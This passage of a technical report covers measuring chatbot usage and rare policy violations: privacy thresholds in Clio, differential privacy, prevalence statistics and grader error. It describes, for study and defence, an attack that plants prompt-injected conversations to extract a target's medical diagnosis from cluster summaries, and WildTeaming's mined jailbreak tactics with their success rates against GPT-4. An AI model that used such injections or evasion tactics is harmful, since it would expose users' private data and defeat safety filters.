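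However, the size of a cluster is a poor estimate of how common a behaviour is. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and small differences in how the model words its summaries can split one behaviour across several. Each conversation goes into only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that roughly 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover more than one topic. The cluster titles are also exaggerated. The model that writes them is prompted to describe harmful behaviour clearly, so it may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice", and a title tends to fit the most worrying conversations in its cluster better than the typical one.

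To estimate how common something is, it is better to have a grader answer the same question about every conversation and then count the answers. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes how OpenAI took this approach in its 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT. An automated filter first removed personal details from the chats. Models then gave each chat labels from five fixed lists, the longest of which had 333 entries, and OpenAI published only results that combined at least 100 users. If a use was missing from the lists, it could show up only as a large number of chats labelled "other".

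Fixed questions can also show how often two things occur together, if the analyst counts the combination. *SHIP* (2026), which proposes a newer method of usage analysis, notes that methods which discover their own categories have mostly released a separate count for each attribute. If 3% of conversations concern disputes at work and 2% mention sleeplessness, the share that involve both, as Marta's does, could be anything from zero to 2%.

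In practice the two approaches are used together. Anthropic recommends counting with fixed categories and then clustering the conversations in each category to see what it contains. Clustering can also come first. If a cluster contains an unexpected behaviour, someone writes a precise definition of it, and a grader then counts it in a fresh sample.

### Who disappears below the minimum

A minimum cluster size protects people like Marta, but it also hides harms that affect few accounts. Suppose a company samples 100,000 conversations and keeps only clusters with at least 50 conversations from at least 25 accounts. These thresholds and the groups below are invented.

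| Group in the sample | Conversations | Accounts | Does it get its own cluster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a birthday speech | 60 | 55 | Yes |
| Coaching in extreme fasting, given to a few heavy users | 180 | 12 | No, too few accounts |
| Advice on stalking a former partner | 40 | 40 | No, too few conversations |

The fasting conversations are three times as common as the birthday speeches, and the 12 people having them average 15 each, but an analyst would see only the speeches. Anthropic merges some clusters that are too small to release, so the fasting conversations might become part of a larger cluster. In a cluster of 3,000 conversations called "Give advice on diet and exercise", however, they would be just as hard to notice.

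Counting with a fixed grader solves only part of this problem. A grader could find all 180 conversations, but a rule that every published result must combine data from at least 100 users would keep the count from being published. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare but serious behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. A company can turn off the minimums for its own safety work, as Anthropic does, so it may know about a harm that does not appear in anything it publishes.

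Thresholds also sometimes fail to hide what they are supposed to. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations, where 70% of users showed low frustration and 29% showed medium frustration. Even if the company suppresses the third category, a reader can work out that one conversation showed high frustration. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person.

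### An attack with planted conversations

An attacker who can add conversations to the data can get around the protection of a minimum cluster size. If a cluster needs 50 conversations and the attacker supplies 49 that closely resemble one target's, the published description is in effect about the target. Annamalai and colleagues tested this on their own copy of Clio, using public WildChat conversations mixed with invented medical ones. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the diagnosis. The planted conversations also contained hidden instructions to the models in the pipeline, a technique called prompt injection.

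With Claude models in the pipeline, the best version of the attack found the diagnosis in 39% of 100 cases. A model that guessed from the age, gender and symptom alone was right in 22%, so the attack owed much of its success to information that did not come from Clio. A more cautious version guessed only when a cluster description contained the answer. It made no guess in 83% of cases and was right in all of the other 17%. The paper's headline figure, "up to 65%", comes from a copy of Clio that used Qwen, a family of open models. Anthropic had not designed the prompts for those models.

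The attack became much harder as the dataset grew. With 100,000 conversations and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the cautious version still found the diagnosis in 2% of cases with Claude models. The attack would be harder still in real use, because these experiments always included the target's conversation in the data. If a company analysed a random 1% of its traffic, 99 out of 100 targets would not be in the sample, and the attacker would have to plant roughly a hundred times as many conversations to get enough of them into it.

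Anthropic similarly considers the attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward, because it publishes the dates of a study only afterwards and staff review the clusters before release. It also had privacy researchers at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to identify users from the results of the 2026 pilot. They identified nobody, although they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the Imperial team did not test planted conversations, and that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance.

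On the evidence so far, this attack would be a very inefficient way to learn a particular stranger's diagnosis. The failure of the privacy check is harder to dismiss. Annamalai and colleagues ran the check on 163 cluster descriptions, across four model families, from which their attack had extracted a diagnosis. It flagged none of them and gave more than half the top score. This is partly reasonable, because a description of a middle-aged man with a common illness fits thousands of people and so passes Anthropic's scale. But an attacker who already knows who the man is learns what illness he has, and a check that looks only at the text can't account for what a reader already knows.

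The privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines writes in *Research highlight*, a post on his blog *Ted is writing things*, that he was mildly surprised that Clio lacked any provable guarantee. He did not criticise it at the time because its layers of protection sounded reasonable and nobody had demonstrated a real risk.

### Differential privacy and what it costs

Differential privacy is a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker knows. It limits how much one person's data can change a published result. Let *x* be a set of conversations, and *x*′ the same set with one conversation added or removed. A randomised process *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *E* of possible results,

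Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + δ.

A small ε means strong privacy. At ε = 0.1, and leaving δ aside, no result is more than about 1.1 times as likely with Marta's conversation in the data as without it, so an attacker who sees the result learns almost nothing about her. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and at ε = 5 it is 148. The δ allows for some probability that the limit fails, typically a tiny one such as 1 in 100,000.

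The usual way to meet this condition is to add random noise. Suppose that 130 conversations concern unpaid wages. The company publishes 130 plus a random whole number, which may be negative and whose probability falls by a factor of e^ε with every step away from zero. With ε = 1, the noise is no more than 3 in either direction about 97% of the time. Noise of that size hardly affects a count of 130 but obscures a count of 2. Differential privacy therefore hides rare behaviour, as a minimum cluster size does, because a result that reliably revealed one conversation would break the guarantee.

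Clio's output is text, and Tamkin and colleagues thought such a guarantee was difficult to give for rich written descriptions. Liu and colleagues at Google avoided this difficulty by making the text depend only on noisy numbers. Their system, Urania, summarises and embeds each conversation much as Clio does, and then works as follows.

1. A differentially private version of k-means produces cluster centres. Each conversation goes to its nearest centre, but the system never publishes who went where.
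2. The system adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those that appear too small.
3. For a sample of conversations in each cluster, a model picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Marta's might be "employment", "wages" and "letter".
4. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent keywords.
5. A model writes the cluster's description from those keywords alone.

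The model in the last step receives only the noisy keywords, not the conversations. Anything computed only from differentially private results is itself differentially private, so even a model that follows an attacker's instructions cannot reveal more about the conversations than the noisy keywords do. The fixed list also needs protection, because a rare word on it could identify someone. Google can build the list from public conversations, or from private ones with another noisy step that keeps a word only if enough conversations contain it.

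Each step that processes the conversations weakens the privacy guarantee, and the steps' values of ε add up. Liu and colleagues tried several settings on a public collection of chatbot conversations and measured how many of the topics found by a simplified copy of Clio also appeared in Urania's descriptions.

| Google's name for the setting | ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|---|
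| No privacy | no limit | no limit | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 27% |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 8% |

The clustering caused much of the loss. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest private setting to 300 at the strongest, and some cluster centres were so far from any real conversation that no conversations belonged to them. Liu and colleagues could not tell which topics disappeared first. They suspect that the private clustering systematically leaves out certain kinds of conversation, which would be a serious problem for anyone looking for unusual harms.

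A language model that compared private and non-private descriptions with the original conversations chose the private ones as better 62% to 70% of the time, perhaps because the keywords kept them short. This is weak evidence of quality, and both kinds averaged below 1.4 when a model scored them separately on a scale from 1 to 5.

Even the strongest setting is less strict than its name suggests. Counting the privacy spent on cluster sizes and on building the keyword list, ε comes to 5 for "high privacy" and 17 for "very low privacy", where the formula permits a factor of about 24 million. These are limits for the worst case, and real attacks usually achieve much less. Annamalai and colleagues tried theirs on a version of Urania with ε = 25. With Claude models, the share of the attacker's confident guesses that were right fell from 100% to 48%, because the noise often put the wrong disease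 in the description. At ε = 50 it was 65%. (Peter Kairouz of Google is an author of both papers.)

Urania's guarantee also covers each conversation separately, not everything a person contributes. If someone contributes ten conversations on the same subject, their ε is roughly ten times as large, which means a weaker guarantee. Heavy users of companion chatbots would therefore have the weakest protection, though they may have the most they want to keep private. Liu and colleagues describe protecting whole users as an open problem.

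Google has continued with the approach despite these drawbacks. Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, presented it to a wider audience as a way for companies to improve their products. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026), a Google study of how people generate and edit images, combines Urania's clusters with multiple-choice questions about each conversation, and adds noise to both. The noise has little effect on results about common uses like those, but a safety team investigating 12 accounts needs a different tool, with tight controls on who may use it.

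### Whose conversations are missing

All of these methods describe only the conversations that are sampled. Clio's published results exclude business customers, whether they use Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans or the API, so they leave out company help desks, tutoring apps and companion chatbots that other firms have built on Claude. Anthropic runs Clio on some API traffic for safety investigations but doesn't publish those results. The safety runs also exclude certain organisations whose contracts forbid Anthropic to keep their data.

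The 2026 pilot had the same limits. It covered people on the Free, Pro and Max plans. For Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, it included only those who had agreed to let the company train its models on their data. Programmers who work on confidential code seem more likely to refuse. If they also use the tool differently, METR's estimates of the time it saves will not apply to them.

Anthropic does not explain in its account of the pilot how the pilot handled temporary chats or chats that users had deleted. A company can't analyse conversations it has erased, and these are unlikely to be a random sample, since people have more reason to delete embarrassing or incriminating conversations than ordinary ones. News publishers and OpenAI have considered deleted ChatGPT conversations important enough to fight over in court.

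How a company samples conversations also affects what a percentage means. Tamkin and colleagues sometimes sampled conversations directly, which gives each one the same chance of being selected. At other times they sampled Claude's responses and took the conversations they came from, which favours long conversations. A behaviour that appears mostly in long role-plays would look more common in the second kind of sample, even if both samples covered the same users in the same week.

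Suppose a grader can examine 70% of all conversations and finds a violation in 0.1% of them. If the rate among the missing 30% is 0.5%, because people who expect trouble use temporary chats, the true prevalence is 0.22%. If the missing conversations are all harmless business use, the true prevalence is 0.07%. Examining ten times as many of the available conversations would make the 0.1% estimate more precise but would not show which prevalence is closer to the truth.

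## Estimating how often a rare violation occurs

Even a company that could examine every conversation would struggle to measure a prevalence as low as Meta's 0.02%. A sample of ordinary size contains few violations, and a grader that correctly passes 99.9% of harmless responses still produces more false flags than true ones. Adversarial testing helps with part of the problem of grader errors, because its transcripts include confirmed violations that the company can use to test the grader.

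### How large the sample has to be

If 0.02% of responses break the rules, a random sample of 100,000 responses contains 20 violations on average. A company that finds 20 can be 95% confident only that the true rate is between about 12 and 31 per 100,000. The relative margin of error is roughly 2/√*k*, where *k* is the number of violations found, so a 10% margin requires about 400 violations, or about 2 million responses at this rate.

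Changes in the rate of a rare violation are also hard to detect. If a new filter halves the rate from 0.02% to 0.01%, the company needs about 235,000 responses from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

A chatbot may produce violations even if a sample of its responses contains none. If the prevalence is *p*, the chance that *n* independent responses contain no violation is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so the 95% upper bound on the prevalence is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. At this confidence level, 1,000 responses with no violations rule out only rates above 0.3%, and it takes 15,000 to rule out rates above 0.02%.

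*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) applied this rule to Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where four of the paper's six authors work. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found six that involved suicide or self-harm. Ash had offered crisis resources in all six, so the upper bound on failures is 3/600, or 0.5% of conversations. The bound is this low because it counts all 600 conversations, most of which gave Ash no opportunity to fail. Among conversations that do involve suicide or self-harm, zero failures in six is compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%.

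The formulas above also assume that the sampled responses are independent. Suppose every conversation has 20 responses, and any conversation with sexual responses has ten of them. A sample of 5,000 whole conversations contains 100,000 responses, but at a prevalence of 0.02%, only two of the conversations on average contain anything sexual. About one such sample in seven would contain none. Sampling one response from each of 100,000 conversations avoids this problem, and the grader can still read the earlier messages for context.

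### Why most of the flags are wrong

Suppose the company's grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, which would be very good for a language model applying a written policy. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless responses it flags, is then 0.1%.

| In a sample of 100,000 responses | Violations | Harmless responses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 100 | 118 |
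| Not flagged | 2 | 99,880 | 99,882 |
| Total | 20 | 99,980 | 100,000 |

The grader flags 0.118% of responses, nearly six times the true prevalence, and only 15% of its flags are correct. The two violations it misses affect the estimate far less than its false positives do.

The same arithmetic applies when Pinterest measures how often its users see posts that violate its policies. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe a system that has run daily for over a year. They calculate that at a prevalence of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags false. Pinterest therefore writes its grading prompts to keep false positives as low as possible while requiring a minimum sensitivity. It also treats a sudden rise in measured prevalence as suspect until staff check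 it, because grader error on rare content mostly pushes the figure upwards.

Ash's grader is an example from a real chatbot. In the 600 conversations, it flagged all six that clinicians had confirmed and correctly passed 589 of the other 594, a specificity of 99.2%. Only 6 of its 11 flags were right, even though suicide and self-harm came up in 1% of those conversations, 50 times the rate in the worked example.

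### Correcting the flagged share

If the company knows the grader's error rates, it can work backwards from the flagged share to the prevalence. The earlier formula for a measured attack success rate also describes the flagged share, with prevalence in place of *α*. Collecting the terms that contain the prevalence gives

flagged share = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × prevalence,

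and therefore

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) takes the same approach. Rogan and Gladen published the formula, now named after them, in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the worked example, it gives (0.00118 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.00018 / 0.899, or 0.02%.

The correction works here only because the example assumes the company knows the specificity exactly. The next table keeps the flagged share at 0.118% and the sensitivity at 90%, and varies the false-positive rate the company believes its grader has.

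| Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.076% |
| 0.09% | 0.031% |
| 0.10% | 0.020% |
| 0.11% | 0.009% |
| 0.15% | −0.036% |

An error of a hundredth of a percentage point in the false-positive rate changes the corrected prevalence by about half, and a slightly larger error makes it negative. Errors in sensitivity matter much less. If sensitivity were 60% instead of 90%, the corrected prevalence would be 0.030%.

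Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected estimate, which shows how many human labels it needs. Write *π* for the prevalence, *F* for the flagged share among *n* graded responses, *s* for the sensitivity measured on *m*₁ known violations, and *c* for the specificity measured on *m*₀ known harmless responses. The variance is approximately

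[*F*(1 − *F*)/*n* + (1 − *π*)² *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + *π*² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* + *c* − 1)².

When violations are rare, *π*² is tiny and (1 − *π*)² is almost 1, so nearly all the uncertainty from human labelling comes from estimating the specificity. Estimating the sensitivity from 20 known violations adds a margin of error of only 0.003 percentage points, while estimating the specificity from 1,000 known harmless responses adds 0.22 points, which is 11 times the prevalence.

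To estimate the false-positive rate to within 0.01 percentage points, people would have to label about 384,000 harmless responses. That defeats the purpose, since that many real responses would contain about 77 violations, which people could simply count. A result from Lee and colleagues implies much the same. If a grader's sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, their correction beats counting the human labels directly only when the true rate is between about 6% and 94%. For the correction to be better at a true rate of 0.02%, both would have to exceed 99.98%.

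Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure, but applies the correction when the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence. In the worked example, the false-positive rate is 85% of the measured prevalence, so the uncorrected figure would be badly wrong and the corrected one would be unreliable.

### Checking the flags by hand

It is usually more efficient to have people read only what the grader flags. The share of flags that turn out to be right is called the precision, and

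prevalence = flagged share × precision / sensitivity.

Specificity no longer appears in the formula, because the reviewers remove the false positives. If they read 300 randomly chosen flags from a very large sample and confirm 46, the precision is about 15%, plus or minus 4 points. The estimated prevalence is then between 0.015% and 0.025%, provided the sensitivity is 90%. Using 300 labels this way gives a better estimate than using 100,000 to measure specificity.

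In the audit of Ash, which covered 20,000 conversations, clinicians reviewed those that Slingshot's grader had flagged and its separate safety filter had missed. They found three in which a user discussed self-harm and received no crisis resources, a rate of 0.015% across all 20,000. Stamatis and colleagues then allowed for cases that the grader might have missed. Its sensitivity was estimated from six conversations and could have been as low as 54%, which would raise the estimated rate to 0.028%. They did not account for sampling error, which matters more. Even with a perfect grader, a count of three is compatible with true rates from about 0.003% to 0.044%.

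This method intrudes on privacy because somebody reads private conversations, and in the worked example 85% of them contain no violation. The estimate also depends on the grader's sensitivity. If the grader catches 45% of violations instead of the assumed 90%, the true prevalence is twice the reported one, and the flagged conversations would not reveal the mistake.

### Using test transcripts as known violations

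Sensitivity is hard to measure in real traffic because violations are rare. At a rate of 0.02%, people would have to read about a million responses to find 200 violations. Adversarial testing produces many violations that people can read without invading anyone's privacy. *Fake Friend* alone reports 638 harmful ChatGPT responses, labelled by hand.

People confirm which test responses break the policy that the grader applies. The grader labels those responses without seeing the human verdicts, and the share it flags is its estimated sensitivity. If it flags 180 of 200, the estimate is 90%, with a range of about 85% to 93%. The six real cases in the Ash sample gave a range of 54% to 100%.

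Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction stays unbiased even when violations are far more common in the labelled tests than in real traffic, provided that the grader catches the same fraction of violations and passes the same fraction of harmless responses in both. But the way the testers found the violations matters. If an automated test kept only the responses that this same grader had flagged, the grader will appear to have a sensitivity of 100%.

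The condition about equal error rates is the weak point, because violations in tests can differ from ordinary ones. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of a model's output could raise a safety grader's miss rate on harmful responses by up to 24 percentage points. If a grader caught 90% of test violations but only 66% of real ones, a reported prevalence of 0.020% should have been 0.027%, a tolerable error for most purposes. Some attacks led certain graders to pass every harmful response, though such outputs are rare in ordinary use.

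The bias can go in either direction. Testers try to get complete, explicit answers, which are easy to recognise, while a real violation may be one bad sentence in a long and otherwise kind reply. But attacks can also produce garbled or disguised text that is harder to grade than anything an ordinary user sees. Real users also do things no tester would think of. One Ash user invented a code of shapes and colours to indicate self-harm and how urgent it was, and Slingshot's safety filter did not react when the user later wrote only in the code.

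A company can reduce the problem by writing tests that resemble real conversations and by reporting sensitivity separately for each kind of violation. It can also have people read a random sample of unflagged conversations, but at a rate of 0.02% they would need a very large sample to find a single miss.

### Why specificity needs ordinary conversations

Test transcripts are much less useful for measuring specificity, because their harmless responses are mostly refusals of dangerous requests. Harmless responses in real traffic include recipes, homework help, crime fiction and answers to a nurse's questions about overdoses, so a grader that never flags a refusal might still wrongly flag the crime fiction.

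*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows how badly graders can do on test material. Its researchers ran common attacks on four open models and had people label 6,642 outputs that one safety grader had scored as harmful. The people judged only 1,437 of them (about 22%) harmful. On an equal mix of harmful and harmless outputs from this set, other graders were on average only slightly more accurate than chance, and their accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the topic. These outputs were unusually hard because a grader had already misclassified every harmless one. The results are therefore weak evidence about accuracy on ordinary chats, and a specificity measured on such outputs would be useless for correcting a usage statistic.

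Dobi and colleagues draw Pinterest's validation posts from the same random sample as the measurement, because error rates on a set chosen for convenience can differ from those on the posts users see. Doing the same for a chatbot means having people read some private conversations. Public collections such as WildChat can only partly replace these.

The flagged share alone limits how high the false-positive rate can be. False flags can't outnumber all flags, so a grader that flags 0.118% of real responses has a false-positive rate of at most about 0.118% on that traffic. An estimate of 0.15% from another set of responses must be too high for this traffic, and using it would produce a negative prevalence estimate. The flagged share also limits the prevalence, which can't exceed 0.13% if the sensitivity is 90%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses limits like these formally,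 combining a few human labels and many grader labels with bounds on how wrong the grader can be.

### Microsoft's detectors for psychological risk

Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, argue that a company can't observe from its logs whether a chatbot has made someone emotionally dependent, because the effect varies from person to person and develops over many conversations. The team, all at Microsoft, instead built detectors for eight chatbot behaviors that could plausibly contribute to harms like this. In four of them, the chatbot claims to have consciousness, emotions, a body or a human past. In the other four, it asks the user to stay for the chatbot's sake, presents itself as better than human company, promises to agree whatever happens, or helps the user spy on someone.

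The researchers trained the detectors on artificial data. For each behaviour, software generated 700 single prompts and 300 longer scenarios designed to provoke it, and ran them on several commercial models. Another model then labelled the 47,062 usable responses for all eight behaviours, voting three times on each. Despite these prompts, only 2.7% of the labels were positive. One human annotator checked 2,959 labels, chosen to include enough positives, and agreed with the model on 92.4%.

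Akpinar and colleagues compared four detectors: a linear classifier on response embeddings, a small neural network on the same embeddings, a language model acting as judge, and a cascade that sends the judge only the responses that the linear classifier marks as suspicious. The table gives each detector's precision and sensitivity on human-labelled responses from the artificial data, averaged over the eight behaviours. It also gives the share of responses that each detector flagged in a random sample of English WildChat conversations containing 10,066 responses.

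| Detector | Precision | Sensitivity | WildChat responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 76% | 74% | 3.2% |
| Neural network | 80% | 71% | 3.8% |
| Language-model judge | 80% | 78% | 0.4% |
| Cascade | 86% | 76% | 1.5% |

The cascade has the best precision, and on WildChat it needs 97% fewer calls to the judge than judging everything would. But four detectors with similar scores on the artificial data differ almost tenfold in how much they flag in the same real conversations. The cascade's 1.5% flag rate is also odd because it is higher than the judge's alone, even though the cascade flags a response only if the judge also flags it. That should not happen unless the judge's answers changed a great deal between runs.

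These flag rates don't measure prevalence, and Akpinar and colleagues don't claim they do. They had people check flagged responses in some of the outside datasets to estimate precision, but nobody labelled a representative sample of the unflagged responses, so sensitivity on those datasets is unknown. Precision also varied with the data. On a small public set of responses from conversations linked to delusions, 97% of the cascade's flags were correct, compared with 66% of the linear classifier's. On conversations with the companion chatbot Replika, the estimates were 76% and 38%, with wide margins of error.

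The judge flagged 26.7% of Replika's responses for claiming a physical body, and most of those contained role-play stage directions between asterisks. Akpinar and colleagues had excluded role-play when they generated the training data, and they could not tell whether the judge was correctly counting stage directions as claims or wrongly flagging fiction. The rate for a companion chatbot therefore depends partly on whether the definition should cover role-play.

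They also warn against assuming that a detector's calibration will carry over to deployment. A detector is calibrated if, among the responses it scores at 0.8, about 80% really show the behaviour. A large change in how common the behaviour is will break this calibration. Suppose a fifth of the labels in a test set are positive, and a detector has the cascade's precision of 86% and sensitivity of 76%. Its false-positive rate is then about 3%. In traffic where 1% of responses show the behaviour, the same detector's precision would be about 20%, even if its error rates stayed the same. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which audited 448 transfers of calibrated scores between subject areas, similarly treats calibration as depending on the data as well as the grader.

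Akpinar and colleagues suggest validating detectors on artificial and public data so that staff don't routinely have to read users' conversations. This is reasonable for choosing a detector and finding its blind spots, but it can't provide the false-positive rate on the company's own traffic, which is the most important input to the Rogan–Gladen correction.

### Limits and comparisons

A company may only need to know whether violations are below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts a limit on violations into a limit on flags, then lowers it to allow for uncertainty about the grader. With the grader from the worked example, a limit of 0.05% on violations becomes 0.145% on flags. If people have labelled only 1,000 harmless responses, the allowance for uncertainty is about 0.16 percentage points, more than the limit itself, so no chatbot could pass, however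 many responses the grader reads. With about 37,000 labelled harmless responses, a chatbot with 0.118% of its responses flagged would just pass.

Comparisons between chatbots are no easier to correct, because a grader's error rates can differ from one chatbot to the next, as they do in adversarial tests. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had the same graders mark two models' answers to exam questions. On biology, one grader's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for one model's answers but only 1.09 for the other's, and random guessing would give 1. In one subject, correcting both models' results with the same error rates ranked the models in the wrong order with high confidence.

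Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, found the same problem with successive versions of coding agents, using software tests as an independent check on their work. Correcting the new version's score with the graders' error rates on the old version raised the average error of the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. The graders also accepted more of the failed solutions when a more capable agent had written them, perhaps because they looked more convincing.

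When violations are rare, a very small change in the grader's behaviour can distort the estimate. If a new chatbot version's writing style raises the false-positive rate from 0.10% to 0.12%, the flagged share rises to 0.138%. A company that still corrects with the old rate would report that prevalence had doubled to 0.042%, even though the chatbot breaks its rules as often as before. Li recommends labelling fresh outputs from both versions whenever they are compared, and found that using the grader saves little of that work. With 80 hand-labelled tasks, adding the grader's verdicts narrowed the margin of error by only 5%.

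## Writing tests from real conversations and weighting the results by usage

A company can use known violations from adversarial tests to check the grader it runs on real traffic. Real traffic, in turn, contains prompts that testers would not have thought of. To estimate prevalence from test results, the company can weight each kind of prompt by how often it occurs in real traffic.

### Evasion tactics from public chat logs

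Testers who invent every prompt cover only the tricks they already know. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI and three universities, collected tricks from people who had used a chatbot without being asked to test its safeguards.

The researchers took single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged in two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. They gave the prompts to an open model with light safety training and kept the roughly 16,850 that drew a harmful response. They read about 200 of these, defined 35 evasion tactics, and used GPT-4 to search the full set for those tactics and new ones. GPT-4 found about 105,000 uses of a tactic, or about six per prompt, which the researchers grouped by similarity into about 5,700 clusters.

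The two collections yielded 2,526 and 3,903 clusters separately, so only about 740 seem to have appeared in both. With so little overlap, a third collection would probably have added many more. The counts measure variety, not frequency. The researchers selected for problematic prompts twice, first with the moderation filter and then with the open model, so a tactic that is common among the 16,850 prompts could still be very rare in ordinary use.

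To make new attacks, a language model rewrote plain harmful requests using random combinations of the tactics. Against GPT-4, these attacks succeeded for 80% of requests, compared with 79% for PAIR, an established automated method. The mined tactics helped more with finding several different attacks that worked. Averaged over the tasks of finding one, two, three, four and five different attacks within 30 tries, the success rate was 60%, compared with 45% for PAIR. Finding several attacks matters more to a developer, who has to fix all the weaknesses and not just the first.

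The same project produced a public training set of 262,000 prompts with responses. *WildTeaming at Scale* explains that some of the prompts are harmless but look like harmful requests, so that a model trained on them does not learn to refuse everything that resembles an attack. Such prompts can also help to measure a grader's specificity, which ordinary adversarial tests are poorly suited to measuring. The Allen Institute (Ai2) also released WildGuard, a moderation model, along with 92,000 labelled examples in 13 risk categories.

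### Prompts that made earlier models fail

OpenAI takes test prompts from its own traffic. The system cards (safety reports) that it publishes with new models include results on "Challenging Prompts", real users' prompts that made earlier models misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) lists these results beside the rates that OpenAI's graders found in real ChatGPT responses. The table shows six of the paper's nine categories for GPT-5.4.

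| Category | Failure rate on Challenging Prompts | Violations per 100,000 real responses | First rate divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | about 330 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | about 1,230 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | about 60 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | about 150 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0 |

Multiplying all the test failure rates by a single factor would not give the violation rates in real use. In testing, GPT-5.4 failed on violence prompts two and a half times as often as on sexual ones, but in real use sexual violations were eight times as common as violent ones.

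Part of the reason is that a prompt enters the set only if some model has failed on it. Suppose a million prompts each have a 0.1% chance of causing a violation. About 1,000 will cause one and enter the test set, and if the company runs those 1,000 again on the same model, about one will fail. Now suppose 1,000 of the million prompts always fail and the rest never do. The real violation rate is again 0.1%, but the failure rate on the test set is 100%. The test result therefore depends heavily on whether failures are concentrated in a few prompts, and is a poor measure of how common they are.

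A test set made of old failures can also miss new ones. Four successive models failed 0.0% of the extremism prompts, while the rate in real responses went from 0.1 to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6 per 100,000. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the failure rate for non-violent wrongdoing fell from 7.7% to zero on the test, but only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 in real responses.

The real rates are also uncertain, because they come straight from a grader. If the grader wrongly flagged 1 harmless response in 10,000, those errors alone would account for 10 of the 11.4. The prompts are still useful for checking whether a failure the company thought it had fixed has come back.

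### What usage analysis revealed about Anthropic's graders

Usage data can show which tests a grader needs. Tamkin and colleagues used Clio, Anthropic's system for clustering conversations, to look for mistakes in the company's safety classifiers, the graders that flag harmful conversations. A Claude model rated how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, from 1 to 5. The researchers then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures correlated fairly well, at 0.71, and the clusters where they differed pointed to likely mistakes.

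The classifiers flagged too many conversations in clusters about job applications and résumés, possibly because so much personal information looked like an attempt to track someone. They also wrongly flagged security-related programming questions and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters. But they often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and in a cluster of role-play on sensitive themes they flagged only 31% of conversations.

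That 31% is not the classifiers' sensitivity, because some of the role-play may have broken no rule. Tamkin and colleagues also treated the concern score as the truth, although it comes from another model, so the comparison would miss any mistake both models made. The method is more useful for choosing tests than for measuring error rates. Once a company knows that its grader has trouble with résumés and translations, testers can write hundreds of each without reading anyone's conversations.

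In October 2024, Anthropic also used Clio alongside adversarial testing when it released a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. It tested the feature before launch, and afterwards adjusted its safety measures based on what it found with Clio.

In the months before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic worried about several kinds of misuse, including targeted disinformation and the impersonation of candidates or election officials. A model picked out conversations about US politics and voting, Clio grouped them, and staff reviewed the clusters. Many were harmless, such as those explaining the political system. After reviewing others, staff ran Clio again, read some conversations and, in some cases, removed accounts. Most of the election activity that Anthropic removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules also forbid.

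Election tests that covered only disinformation and impersonation would have missed this misuse, so a good set would also include many routine requests for leaflets and speeches. The removals may not reflect the true mix of misuse, though, because a campaign leaflet is easier to recognise than a disinformation operation that spreads its requests over many accounts.

### One safeguard measured both ways

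Judging a safeguard requires both its results under adversarial testing and its refusal rate on real traffic, measured on the same version. Either result alone can mislead, because a filter could pass every adversarial test by blocking all responses, or avoid refusing ordinary users by blocking nothing.

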